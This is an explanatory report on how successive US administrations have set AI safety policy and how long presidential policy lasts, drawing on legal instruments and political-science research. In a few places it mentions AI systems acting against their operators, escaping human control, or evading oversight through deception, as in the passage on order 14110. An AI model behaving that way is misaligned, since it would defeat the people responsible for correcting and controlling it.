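# How US administrations have approached AI safety, and how far policy depends on the president

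## How a US president sets AI policy

US policy on AI safety consists of the orders, rules, agreements and laws the federal government uses to address the risks of AI, especially those of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Four administrations have shaped it: Barack Obama's, which published its first reports on the subject in 2016, Donald Trump's first (2017–2021), Joe Biden's (2021–2025) and Trump's second, in office since January 2025. Nearly all of this policy came from the executive branch, so a president can change much of it alone. How much depends heavily on the legal form his predecessor chose.

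Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates the development or use of AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, a public radio report from October 2026, though some states have passed their own measures. Most of the leading AI developers are American. The companies that the White House gathered to sign a set of safety promises on September 29, 2026, were all US firms: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Their main rivals are Chinese. A president's decision about a few domestic companies therefore affects users and governments in many countries that have no comparable developer of their own.

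### The instruments

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | Time needed to undo it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Any president; the courts; Congress, if the order rests on power it delegated | A day, for a president | Agencies; companies only where a statute allows |
| National security memorandum | The president | As for an executive order | A day, for a president | Agencies |
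| Budget office instruction | The Office of Management and Budget | The same office, or the president through it | Days to months | Agencies; companies through federal contracts |
| Agency rule | An agency with power from a statute | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; the courts | Usually months to years | Companies and individuals |
| Export control | Mainly the Commerce Department, under a statute | The department; Congress | Days to months | Companies, including some abroad |
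| Voluntary commitment | Companies and the White House | Any party, by walking away | At once | Nobody, directly |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over his veto | Congress, by another statute; the courts, if it breaches the Constitution | Usually months to years | Companies, agencies or both |
| Appropriation | Congress, by the same route as a statute | Congress; many lapse after a year | Up to a year, if Congress simply lets it lapse | Agencies |

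An executive order is a signed presidential instruction to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, traces their legal force to two sources: powers that the Constitution gives the president directly, and powers that Congress has delegated to him. Orders remain in force when a president leaves office, but his successor can revoke them immediately and without anyone's approval. George H. W. Bush ordered in 1992 that federal contractors tell their employees they need not join a union; Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009, each within weeks of taking office. One study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified less than 4 percent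 of orders, which is unsurprising because the president can veto a bill that would cancel his own order.

An executive order may have very limited reach. In September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which makes agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order imposes no duty on companies and leaves the statutory definition of AI unchanged. Only Congress can change that definition, so Trump could only tell his science adviser to draft a new one for Congress to consider.

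Revoking an order also leaves in place what agencies did under it. Biden's main AI order, number 14110 of October 2023, required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies are managed, to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. OMB issued two memoranda in 2024, on managing risks and on purchasing. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and two days later the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) described the fate of the guidance as uncertain. Trump needed a further order, on January 23, to make OMB revise the memoranda, as King & Spalding's *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy* (2025) describes. OMB issued replacements in April, a quick turnaround of ten weeks. Such guidance affects companies mostly when they sell to the government, because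 it determines what agencies may buy and on what terms.

A national security memorandum serves the same purpose as an executive order for the military, intelligence agencies and related agencies. Presidents often rename the series, and many of the documents stay classified for years or decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Biden signed one on AI, NSM-25, in October 2024. Trump revoked it in June 2026 in one sentence of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also called for a classified annex within 90 days. Outsiders can therefore compare only the public parts of the two presidents' national security policies.

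Agency rules are harder to make and harder to remove. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court, then repeat the process to repeal the rule. A rule can bind companies directly, with penalties. But an agency can regulate only what a statute lets it regulate, and no statute puts an agency in charge of the safety of AI models in general.

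Export controls, the federal restrictions on supplying technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, are the main exception to this slowness. The Commerce Department runs most of them under a 2018 statute that exempts its rules from most of the usual procedure. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on November 16 the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties whose suppliers need a license. Neither step needed a vote in Congress, nor did the administration's move in the opposite direction in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

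Voluntary commitments are promises companies make to the government that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken. The latest is the White House accord of September 29, 2026, whose six signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that followed on December 3, which were the end of the year for auditors and January 31, 2027, for minimum internal standards. Arnold & Porter point out that regulators or private parties could still sue a signatory for deceptive practices if it breaks its public promises, and that customers may copy the terms into contracts.

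A bill becomes law if both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each house votes to override his veto. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The new majorities will therefore need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to pass an AI law that Trump opposes. Once passed, the law would be hard to repeal, because a repeal would face the same obstacles.

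Congress can extend that protection to something the executive has created by codifying it, which means giving it a basis in statute. Richards gives the example of sanctions on Russia. Congress wrote a series of executive orders into law, so a president who wants to lift the sanctions now has to follow the procedure in the statute. House Republicans hope to codify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, before they lose their majority on January 3, 2027. Their bill proposes $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. That figure is an authorization, which permits a program and sets a spending ceiling. Congress appropriates the money separately and may provide less, or none.

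### What he can do alone

Without going to Congress, a president can direct agencies, tighten or loosen export controls, and ask companies for voluntary commitments. The president can also appoint and dismiss White House advisers without Senate confirmation. Department heads must be confirmed, but the president can dismiss them without the Senate's approval.

The president's strongest lever over domestic companies is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the 1950 law lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defense calls for it. It also lets him offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand production. The government can also use the act to collect information from industry, and Biden relied on it in 2023 to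 make developers report on their most powerful models. These powers expire unless Congress renews them, so any AI policy that relies on them depends on Congress too. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. The extension Congress passed the following month ran only to September 30, 2026.

Presidents issue many documents on AI, but their power has firm limits. A president cannot change a statute. He also cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so White House lawyers put "subject to the availability of appropriations" into NSPM-11, including its passage on a new AI test range. Nor can he cancel state laws by order. Trump wanted federal law to override state AI laws (preemption), but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on such laws. His December 2025 order instead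 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, as Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* reports.

A president also cannot create a lasting licensing system on his own, requiring developers to get the government's permission before they train or release a model. Punishing a company for proceeding without permission requires power over private conduct, and no current statute gives the executive that power over AI models in general. A president could try to interpret an emergency or defense law broadly enough to allow licensing. The Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman when he seized steel mills in 1952, and courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's test from that case: a president's power is greatest where Congress has authorized the act, weakest where he defies a statute, and uncertain in between. Even if courts upheld a licensing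 system, a later president who opposed it could end it.

In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). A lack of legal authority to require this would be enough to explain why he made it a request. But the administration also prefers voluntary cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised cooperation with AI companies over regulation. The order's wording doesn't show which reason mattered more.

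### The offices

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Congress created in 1976, is the White House's science staff. Its director is usually also the president's science adviser, a job with more influence on AI policy than the office's small size suggests. Trump's order of January 23, 2025 put the science adviser, the national security adviser and a "special adviser for AI and crypto" jointly in charge of finding Biden-era measures to drop.

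The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls and can stop a sale. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and measurement methods that companies are mostly free to ignore. Trump's first-term orders gave NIST the lead on technical standards for AI, and it now includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

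The National Cyber Director, a post Congress created in 2021, advises the president on defending computer networks. The job has come to involve more work on AI as models have become better at hacking, and under NSPM-11 the director reviews the methods that defense and intelligence agencies use to test AI.

"AI czar" is a nickname for the adviser the president puts in charge of AI policy. No statute defines the role, so its powers depend on what the president will back. David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was the first to hold it in the second Trump administration and stepped down in 2026. In October Trump gave it to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, along with a new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Clayton also has the legal powers of his intelligence post, which Sacks lacked.

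### What "AI safety" means in Washington

American politicians use the phrase "AI safety" for at least three kinds of danger. Some mean civil rights and consumer harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance, chatbots that hurt children, and the misuse of personal data. In *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026), Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, says she wants rules on what data AI companies may use. Others mean misuse that threatens national security, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Still others mean loss of control, the possibility that a highly capable system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. A politician can hold several of these concerns at once. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI and also worries about jobs and privacy.

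Readers sometimes reach opposite verdicts on the same policy because they focus on different risks. EPIC, a privacy group, faults NSPM-11 in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* for replacing a Biden memorandum that stressed human rights, civil liberties and privacy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts the same memorandum, along with the June order on frontier models, as a sign of growing caution. Trump's memorandum supports both readings. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which bears on loss of control, but gives agencies little detail on how to protect rights. Some of the disagreement is about substance, though. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dismisses parts of Biden's approach as "ideological mandates", while EPIC would keep those protections no matter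 how well the systems obeyed. The memorandum also covers another kind of control, telling agencies to ensure that no supplier can switch off or alter a system the military depends on.

The September accord has different priorities from EPIC's. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, its controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. The summary does not mention discrimination or privacy. A politician could therefore support the whole accord and still oppose most of what a civil rights group calls AI safety.

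### Timeline

- **October 2016:** Obama's White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
- **February 2019:** Trump signs his first executive order on AI.
- **October 2022:** Biden's Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- **October 2023:** Biden signs Executive order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
- **October 2024:** Biden signs NSM-25 on AI and national security.
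- **January 2025:** Trump revokes order 14110 and signs Executive order 14179 on American leadership in AI.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws; his administration agrees to H200 chip sales to China.
- **June 2026:** Trump asks developers for early access to frontier models and replaces NSM-25 with NSPM-11.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord.
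- **November 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress and prepare to take control on January 3, 2027.

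## Theory: when presidential policy outlasts the president

Presidents have left about three-quarters of the executive orders signed since 1937 unrevoked, even though a president can revoke one in a day. The ease of undoing a policy is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. Political scientists have looked for better guides, such as who controls Congress and whether a statute supports the policy. Little of this work concerns AI, but its predictions can be compared with the record of AI policy.

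### The advantage of moving first

For decades the standard account of presidential power came from Richard Neustadt, who argued in 1960 that presidents have few formal powers and succeed mainly by persuading others. On that view, a president's skill and temperament matter enormously. Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, replied that a president often doesn't need to persuade anyone, because he can change policy on his own authority and leave his opponents to organize a response. The Constitution helps him by granting him "the executive power" without defining it.

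Congress usually fails to respond. Its members answer to their own districts and states, so they judge an order by its effect on their voters and gain little from defending Congress as an institution. A bill to reverse the president has to get through committees and both houses, and he needs to block it at only one of these stages. If it passes, he can veto it, and Congress has overridden about 7 percent of vetoes, according to a figure Moe and Howell cite. They consider the courts a bigger threat, because judges serve for life and a few justices can act together more easily than hundreds of legislators. But they still expect judges to side with presidents most of the time, since presidents choose the judges and courts depend on the executive branch to carry out their rulings.

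They illustrate the advantage with a simple model, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose every possible policy lies on a line from 0 to 100. Current policy is at 20, the middle member of Congress wants 40 and the president wants 90. He needs a third of Congress to sustain a veto, and the last member he needs for that third wants 60. If only Congress can start a change, it passes a bill at 40, and the president signs it because he prefers 40 to 20. If he can act alone, he moves policy to 60. Congress would like to return it to 40, but he vetoes the bill and a third of Congress sustains the veto. He can't move policy to 90, because the member at 60 prefers 40 to 90 and would help override him.

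Suppose a successor wants 10 and his own blocking third extends to a member at 30. He can move policy from 60 to 30 without asking Congress. If the policy at 60 were a statute that left him no discretion, he could move it only to 40, because the middle member would reject anything lower. The power that let the first president act therefore also lets his successor change the policy.

Congress has the advantage on new spending, because the president needs it to pass a bill and can't win by blocking one. Moe and Howell call this Congress's trump card, though they note that presidents can start small programs with existing funds and ask for more once the programs have supporters. They also expect presidents to be boldest in foreign policy, where fewer voters have a direct stake.

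Howell developed the argument in *Power without Persuasion* (2003). Foster (2019), in *Intra-Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action*, asks how presidents got into this position, since Congress could sometimes have legislated first and bargained for something in return. The question applies to AI because Congress has had ten years since the first White House reports to pass a broad law.

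Chief executives are less likely to act alone, for example by signing orders, when the other party controls the legislature, according to Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can’t check executive powers* (2019), which reports research by the political scientist Sharece Thrower. A likely reason is that a well-staffed legislature can punish them by holding hearings, cutting budgets or writing narrower laws, while a weak one is less able to do so.

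Moe and Howell expect presidents of both parties to use this power, because they all want to be remembered as strong leaders. Their theory can explain why so much AI policy takes the form of orders, but not why some presidents stress civil rights in those orders and others stress speed.

### How long executive orders last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis to study revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. This method follows each order from the day of signing and estimates what raises or lowers the chance that an order still in force will be revoked. Presidents are more likely to revoke orders signed by a president they disagree with. Orders signed under divided government last longer, probably because presidents facing a hostile Congress write more moderate ones.

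When the data are extended to 2020, a non-ceremonial order has about an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term. A successor from the other party adds about 4.5 percentage points, and signing under unified government adds about 3. These are large increases relative to 11 percent, but most orders survive even when the other party takes over. Thrower's own estimates follow orders over their whole lives, and her main effects are weaker without Ronald Reagan's 1986 revocation of more than 360 obsolete orders at once, which accounts for about 23 percent of the revocations in her data.

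New presidents revoke only some of their predecessors' executive orders. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how executive orders end, counts 25 Clinton orders that George W. Bush revoked in his first year, nine Bush orders that Obama revoked and 11 Obama orders that Trump revoked. Obama had signed 276, according to States United's *Executive (Dis)Order*, so Trump revoked about 4 percent of them. But many of the rest were routine, and a raw count gives an order closing federal offices for a holiday the same weight as one on a major program.

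Revoking an order may also come too late to matter. Obama recalled tracked armored vehicles from local police in 2015. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but by then the government had taken the vehicles back and turned many into scrap. Presidents have revoked about 21 percent of the orders that release, move or assign government property or staff, compared with 30 percent of other orders. In AI policy, chips already delivered to a foreign data center are hard to get back, while a reporting requirement ends as soon as the government stops asking for reports.

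An order can also build support for itself. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a theoretical paper, argues that a sympathetic president can act for a weak group and start a feedback loop that softens opposition to the group's demands. Whether the policy lasts depends on the power of the interest groups involved. On this account, an AI order that helps companies make money should be more likely to last than one whose benefits are spread thinly across the public.

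### How long agencies last

Government agencies end quite often, despite the common claim that they never die. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, the political scientist David Lewis (2002) found that of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by 1997. He used a Cox model, which estimates how each circumstance changes the risk that a surviving agency will end in a given year. His main results were as follows.

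| Circumstance | Yearly risk of termination |
|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half that of an agency created by executive action |
| The president is from a different party than the one in office at the agency's founding | 67 percent higher |
| One party holds the White House and Congress | About double the risk under divided government |
| One party had full control at the founding and the other has it now | 236 percent higher |

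Agencies founded by executive action end sooner than those founded by statute. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimated the difference with nearly the same data. Statutory agencies were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last 15 years and 20 to 30 points more likely to last 50. His model implies that they last about 63 percent longer, with other features held equal.

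Part of the reason is mechanical, since closing a statutory agency usually takes another statute. Lewis argues that the reason is also political, because Congress writes statutes to limit the president's influence over an agency. The agency then tends to produce policies that Congress likes, and the views of the middle member of Congress change more slowly than those of successive presidents. Agencies also lasted longer if their leaders served fixed terms or if the law required seats for both parties, which supports his argument because neither feature makes an agency much harder to abolish. However, he had no direct measure of agencies' policies, so he had to assume that agencies insulated from the president had policies closer to what Congress wanted. He also couldn't measure agencies' support among the people they served, so some statutory agencies may have lasted because they were popular.

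Presidents influence agencies long before they try to close them. Howell and Lewis (2002) point out that presidents have much say in which agencies the government creates and how it designs them, partly through the veto. In Lewis's data, Congress created only 42 percent of the agencies by statute.

Lewis did not count an agency as terminated if the government had only renamed it or moved it whole to another department. When agencies did end, others usually took over their work. For example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis's figures therefore track whether organizations survive and can't show whether an office still does what its founders wanted. CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, would probably count as surviving whatever happened to its mission.

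*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that an agency's risk of termination peaks about five years after it starts, and that the risk is lower under divided government. An office founded around the end of 2023 would reach that age around the end of 2028, just before the next president takes office.

Devins (2026), in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, argues that political will has mattered more than the statutory design of agencies or Supreme Court doctrine on the president's power to dismiss officials. In his account, power in Congress has moved from committees, which were often bipartisan, to party leaders who rely on partisan divisions. A statute still sets out what a president is supposed to do, but it may not stop him from hollowing out an agency if his party controls Congress and declines to object. Lewis's data end in 1997, so they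 can't show whether the protection he measured has since weakened.

### Promises that a successor can cancel

Some policies work only if others spend money expecting them to last. Suppose a testing program would cost an allied government $60 million and bring it $100 million in benefits if American cooperation lasts, but nothing if it doesn't. The program is worth starting only if the chance of lasting cooperation is above 60 percent. Even a sincere president may fail to persuade the ally that cooperation will last, because he can't bind his successor. Political scientists call this a credible commitment problem.

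The same problem affects bargaining in Washington. Lewis describes an argument by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast that the House, the Senate and the president fail to agree on a new policy that would benefit them all, because each fears that another, especially the president, will change it later. Detailed statutes and strict procedures can make a promise to keep the policy believable by removing the opportunity to change it. Lewis points out that this only partly solves the problem, because the election that brings in a hostile president can also bring in a Congress willing to change the law.

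The problem also hurts the president, because allies and companies that doubt his promise will ask for more up front, invest less or keep an alternative ready. It can arise even within a single term. Trump's administration loosened chip sales to China in December 2025 and tightened the rules on overseas data centers in November 2026. A company planning a five-year investment had to consider that Trump might change policy again, as well as what might happen after the next election.

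The best-known evidence is fairly reassuring for allies. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), by Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel, found that non-democracies were more likely to break alliance commitments after a new leader took power with the backing of different groups in society. Such a change made little difference in democracies.

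That finding may not carry over to AI. Alliances are usually formal agreements, and governments spend years building institutions around them, while cooperation on AI testing or access to chips can rest on a memorandum or a license. Hathaway (2009) observes in *Presidential Power over International Law* that presidents make the vast majority of US international agreements on their own. If democracies keep their alliances because many people have to consent to breaking them, an arrangement that one person can end lacks that protection. An ally could reasonably trust the United States to honor a defense treaty but doubt that its own access to American AI will be the same in three years.

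### Is durability desirable?

Not every reversal is a failure. Moe and Howell list several reasons why legislators may prefer to give a president broad discretion, and at least three fit AI closely: the executive has more expertise, the field changes too fast for a detailed law, and some policies need speed and secrecy. The Commerce Department can restrict a chip within weeks of learning how foreign buyers are getting around the rules. A bill takes months or years to pass and may describe the wrong technology by then. For instance, a law that defined dangerous models by the computing power used to train them could miss a model that gained its abilities by computing for longer when it answers questions, and the definition would be as hard to repeal as it was to pass.

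There is also a democratic argument for presidential discretion. Voters choose a president partly to change what the last one did, and a policy that the new president can't change leaves them governed by the choices of an earlier electorate. Lewis found that the agencies that last longest tend to be those presidents control least, and he warned that presidents would therefore preside over an increasingly unmanageable bureaucracy. Discretion also makes it clear whom to blame for a policy. And when nobody knows which safety rules work, a rule that the government can drop quickly is less dangerous to try.

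But the same discretion permits arbitrary decisions. A president who can grant or refuse a license without giving reasons can reward a friendly company, punish a critic or trade away a safety measure for an unrelated concession. In the 1930s, Senator Harry Truman made a related argument for keeping the regulation of waterways out of a cabinet department, telling the Senate that "Transportation should be no political football." The democratic argument is also much weaker for reversals between elections, because a president who drops his own policy after 11 months can't cite a new vote to justify the change.

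Either extreme would be hard to defend for AI. Congress can set in law who decides, on what grounds and with what right of appeal, and leave technical thresholds to an agency that can revise them. Export controls already work partly this way, though with few of the usual procedural checks. This design would protect the agency and its duties better than the rules the agency issues. It would still depend on Congress to notice when a president ignored the law.

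### Predictions for AI policy

These theories give five predictions that the AI record could contradict:

1. The largest reversals come when the White House changes party, and they fall on the most prominent orders while routine ones survive. Large reversals within one president's term would point to the president himself, his advisers or events.
2. Programs with a statute and an appropriation behind them outlast programs that rest on an order alone. It would count against this if a president shut down AI programs that Congress had required and funded, and Congress let him.
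3. Offices survive by changing their mission. A new president keeps the staff and expertise, which are costly to rebuild, and gives them different work. Outright closure would count against this, as would an office that carried on unchanged under a president who opposed its purpose.
4. After Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, Trump signs fewer or more moderate orders on AI, and Congress resists him mainly through budgets. A run of bold new orders would contradict this.
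5. Policy on foreign access to American AI changes more abruptly than domestic policy, and allies respond by paying for alternatives. If they keep relying on American suppliers after a sharp reversal, they may trust Washington more than expected, or they may have nowhere else to go.

These predictions rest on averages across hundreds of agencies and thousands of orders, most of them older than modern AI. The averages can't be used to predict what will happen to any one office. Lewis excluded research institutions and units too small to appear in the government's official manual, so an AI testing center inside a larger agency may not resemble the organizations he studied. Thrower, writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that her study of executive orders focused on outside constraints, and she calls for research on whether the way officials draft an order affects its survival. Counting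 revocations also misses orders that remain in force while agencies quietly ignore them.

Trump's second term may also have no close precedent. States United counts 292 executive orders so far, more than either Obama or George W. Bush signed in eight years. An administration that relies so heavily on orders may not respond to a hostile Congress as earlier ones did.

There are also few administrations to compare. Since Obama's first AI reports, the White House has changed party in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and both Republican administrations have been Trump's. Comparing administrations therefore can't separate what Republicans want from what Trump wants. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as differences between his two terms and the votes of Republicans in Congress who disagree with him.

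## The official texts from 2016 to January 2025

The official texts on AI changed little in 2017 and 2021, when the White House changed parties, which suggests that party alone did not drive AI policy. The sharpest change before 2025 came in October 2023, 11 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Biden ordered companies to report on their most powerful models.

| Text | Main risks named | Who must act | Duties on companies | Main justification |
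|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | Unsafe machines, unfair decisions, lost jobs | Agencies, industry, universities | None | Growth and social benefit |
| Order 13859, February 2019 | Rivals acquiring US technology, loss of public trust | Agencies | None | American leadership |
| Guidance to regulators, November 2020 | Rules that slow innovation, harms from particular uses | Regulators | None | Innovation and growth |
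| Order 13960, December 2020 | Unreliable or unlawful AI in government | Civilian agencies | None | Better services, public trust |
| National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | Falling behind in research, untrustworthy systems | Agencies | None | Research leadership |
| Company commitments, July 2023 | Misuse, theft of models, bias, fake content | Seven companies | Promises without a penalty | Safety, security and trust |
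| Order 14110, October 2023 | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, discrimination, fraud, lost jobs | Agencies and the largest developers | Reports on large models and computing clusters | Benefits depend on managing risks |
| Memorandum NSM-25, October 2024 | Misuse, foreign espionage, abuse of rights by agencies | National security agencies | None (testing is voluntary) | Staying ahead of rivals |

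### Obama's reports

The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy among agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016, three months before Obama left office. The report drew on five public workshops and 161 written responses. Most respondents thought broad regulation of AI would be a mistake at that stage. The council made 23 nonbinding recommendations. It advised agencies to check first whether existing rules, such as those on vehicle safety, already covered a risk.

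It also considered whether superintelligent machines might escape human control, and concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". One reason was that most private-sector experts thought AI as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks was at least decades away. The other was that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term ones.

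The argument from identical policies fails if a useful measure applies specifically to the most advanced systems. A duty to report very large training runs is such a measure, because it would have little point if large models posed no special danger. The council came close to this idea in its twelfth recommendation, which asked industry to keep the government informed about progress, including whether major milestones were near. Seven years later, Biden made part of that request compulsory.

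MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from a nonprofit that studies the risks of highly advanced AI, still called the result "very promising" because the council had recommended research on long-term capabilities. In December, about a month before Obama left office, the Executive Office of the President published a follow-up report on jobs, which called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers whom automation left behind.

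### Trump's first orders

Trump had no binding AI rule to revoke when he took office, and he signed nothing major on AI for two years. In 2019, Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, directed agencies to make AI a research priority, share government data and computing power, train workers and plan for technical standards. It provided no money of its own and left agencies to budget whatever amount was "appropriate". It oddly defined "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which shows how much the order focused on research spending.

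Much of this continued Obama's approach, including support for research and the aim of lowering barriers to new products. The differences were mostly in emphasis. Obama's council had discussed inequality and a more diverse workforce, while Trump's order gave American citizens preference in training programs and warned of "adversarial nations" acquiring American technology.

The order also required guidance for regulators. Russell Vought, director of OMB then and again from 2025, issued it to the heads of all agencies as *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Government’s Momentum in Ensuring Dominance in AI Continues* (2020) explains that the memo made innovation and growth the top priority and set out ten principles, including fairness and non-discrimination, for deciding whether a rule was necessary. Digital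 Watch's *White House issues Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* reports that regulators were to consider new rules only after checking whether existing ones were enough. Obama's council had given similar advice.

But the tone was warier of regulation than in 2016. Feldman (2020), a letter from a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, cited the draft's warning against a "precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard. The draft, reproduced in StratML's *DRAFT Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform particular tasks. It therefore excluded the general systems that some of Obama's advisers had worried about controlling. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* found the final version reasoned and nuanced but raised concerns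 about its long-term effect on regulation.

A month after losing the 2020 election, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). It set nine principles for federal agencies' own use of AI. Their systems had to be lawful, accurate, secure and understandable enough for the people who relied on them. Agencies were also supposed to be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that no longer worked as intended. Each agency had to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses and fix or retire any that broke the principles. The order left out some of the government's most dangerous uses of AI because it excluded the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems.

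### A statute inside a defense bill

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the annual defense authorization bill. Members often attach unrelated measures to that bill because it passes every year, while a separate AI bill might never have reached a vote in both houses. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. He objected to its plan to rename military bases that honored Confederates and to its failure to repeal a law that shields internet platforms from lawsuits. The House voted to override the veto by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, and the bill became law on January 1, 2021.

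The government's main AI statute therefore took effect over the veto of a president who broadly agreed with its AI provisions. Eleven days later, his science office opened the coordinating office that the Act required. The Act wrote much of order 13859's research program into law and authorized more than $6 billion over five years. It also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published under Biden in January 2023.

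Congress similarly directed OMB to consider Trump's principles for government AI, set out in order 13960, when it writes guidance for agencies. The provision is reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal trade and customs law. Congress passed it in December 2022, when Democrats controlled both houses, and Biden signed it. He could have revoked orders 13859 and 13960 at any time during his term, but he left both in force.

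### The commitments of July 2023

Biden's first major text on AI, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022, gave nonbinding advice on discrimination, privacy and the right to an explanation. It appeared about eight weeks before ChatGPT. His later texts kept those concerns and added weapons, hacking and loss of control. The timing suggests that the civil rights material came from the administration's own priorities, while the material on frontier models was a response to events.

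On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September.

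Most of the commitments applied only to future models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model then on the market. The companies could decide what counted as adequate testing, and the White House had no power to inspect the results. But the commitments gave officials a list of practices that the leading developers had already accepted, and Biden turned some of those practices into reporting requirements three months later.

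### Executive order 14110

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order signed on October 30, fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Most of it instructs agencies to write guidelines, study risks, hire specialists and enforce existing law. Its eight principles cover safety, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, government use of AI and cooperation abroad. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government.

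The main exception concerned what the order called dual-use foundation models. These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
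- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically against many targets;
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

Neither of Trump's first-term orders mentions anything like the last of these.

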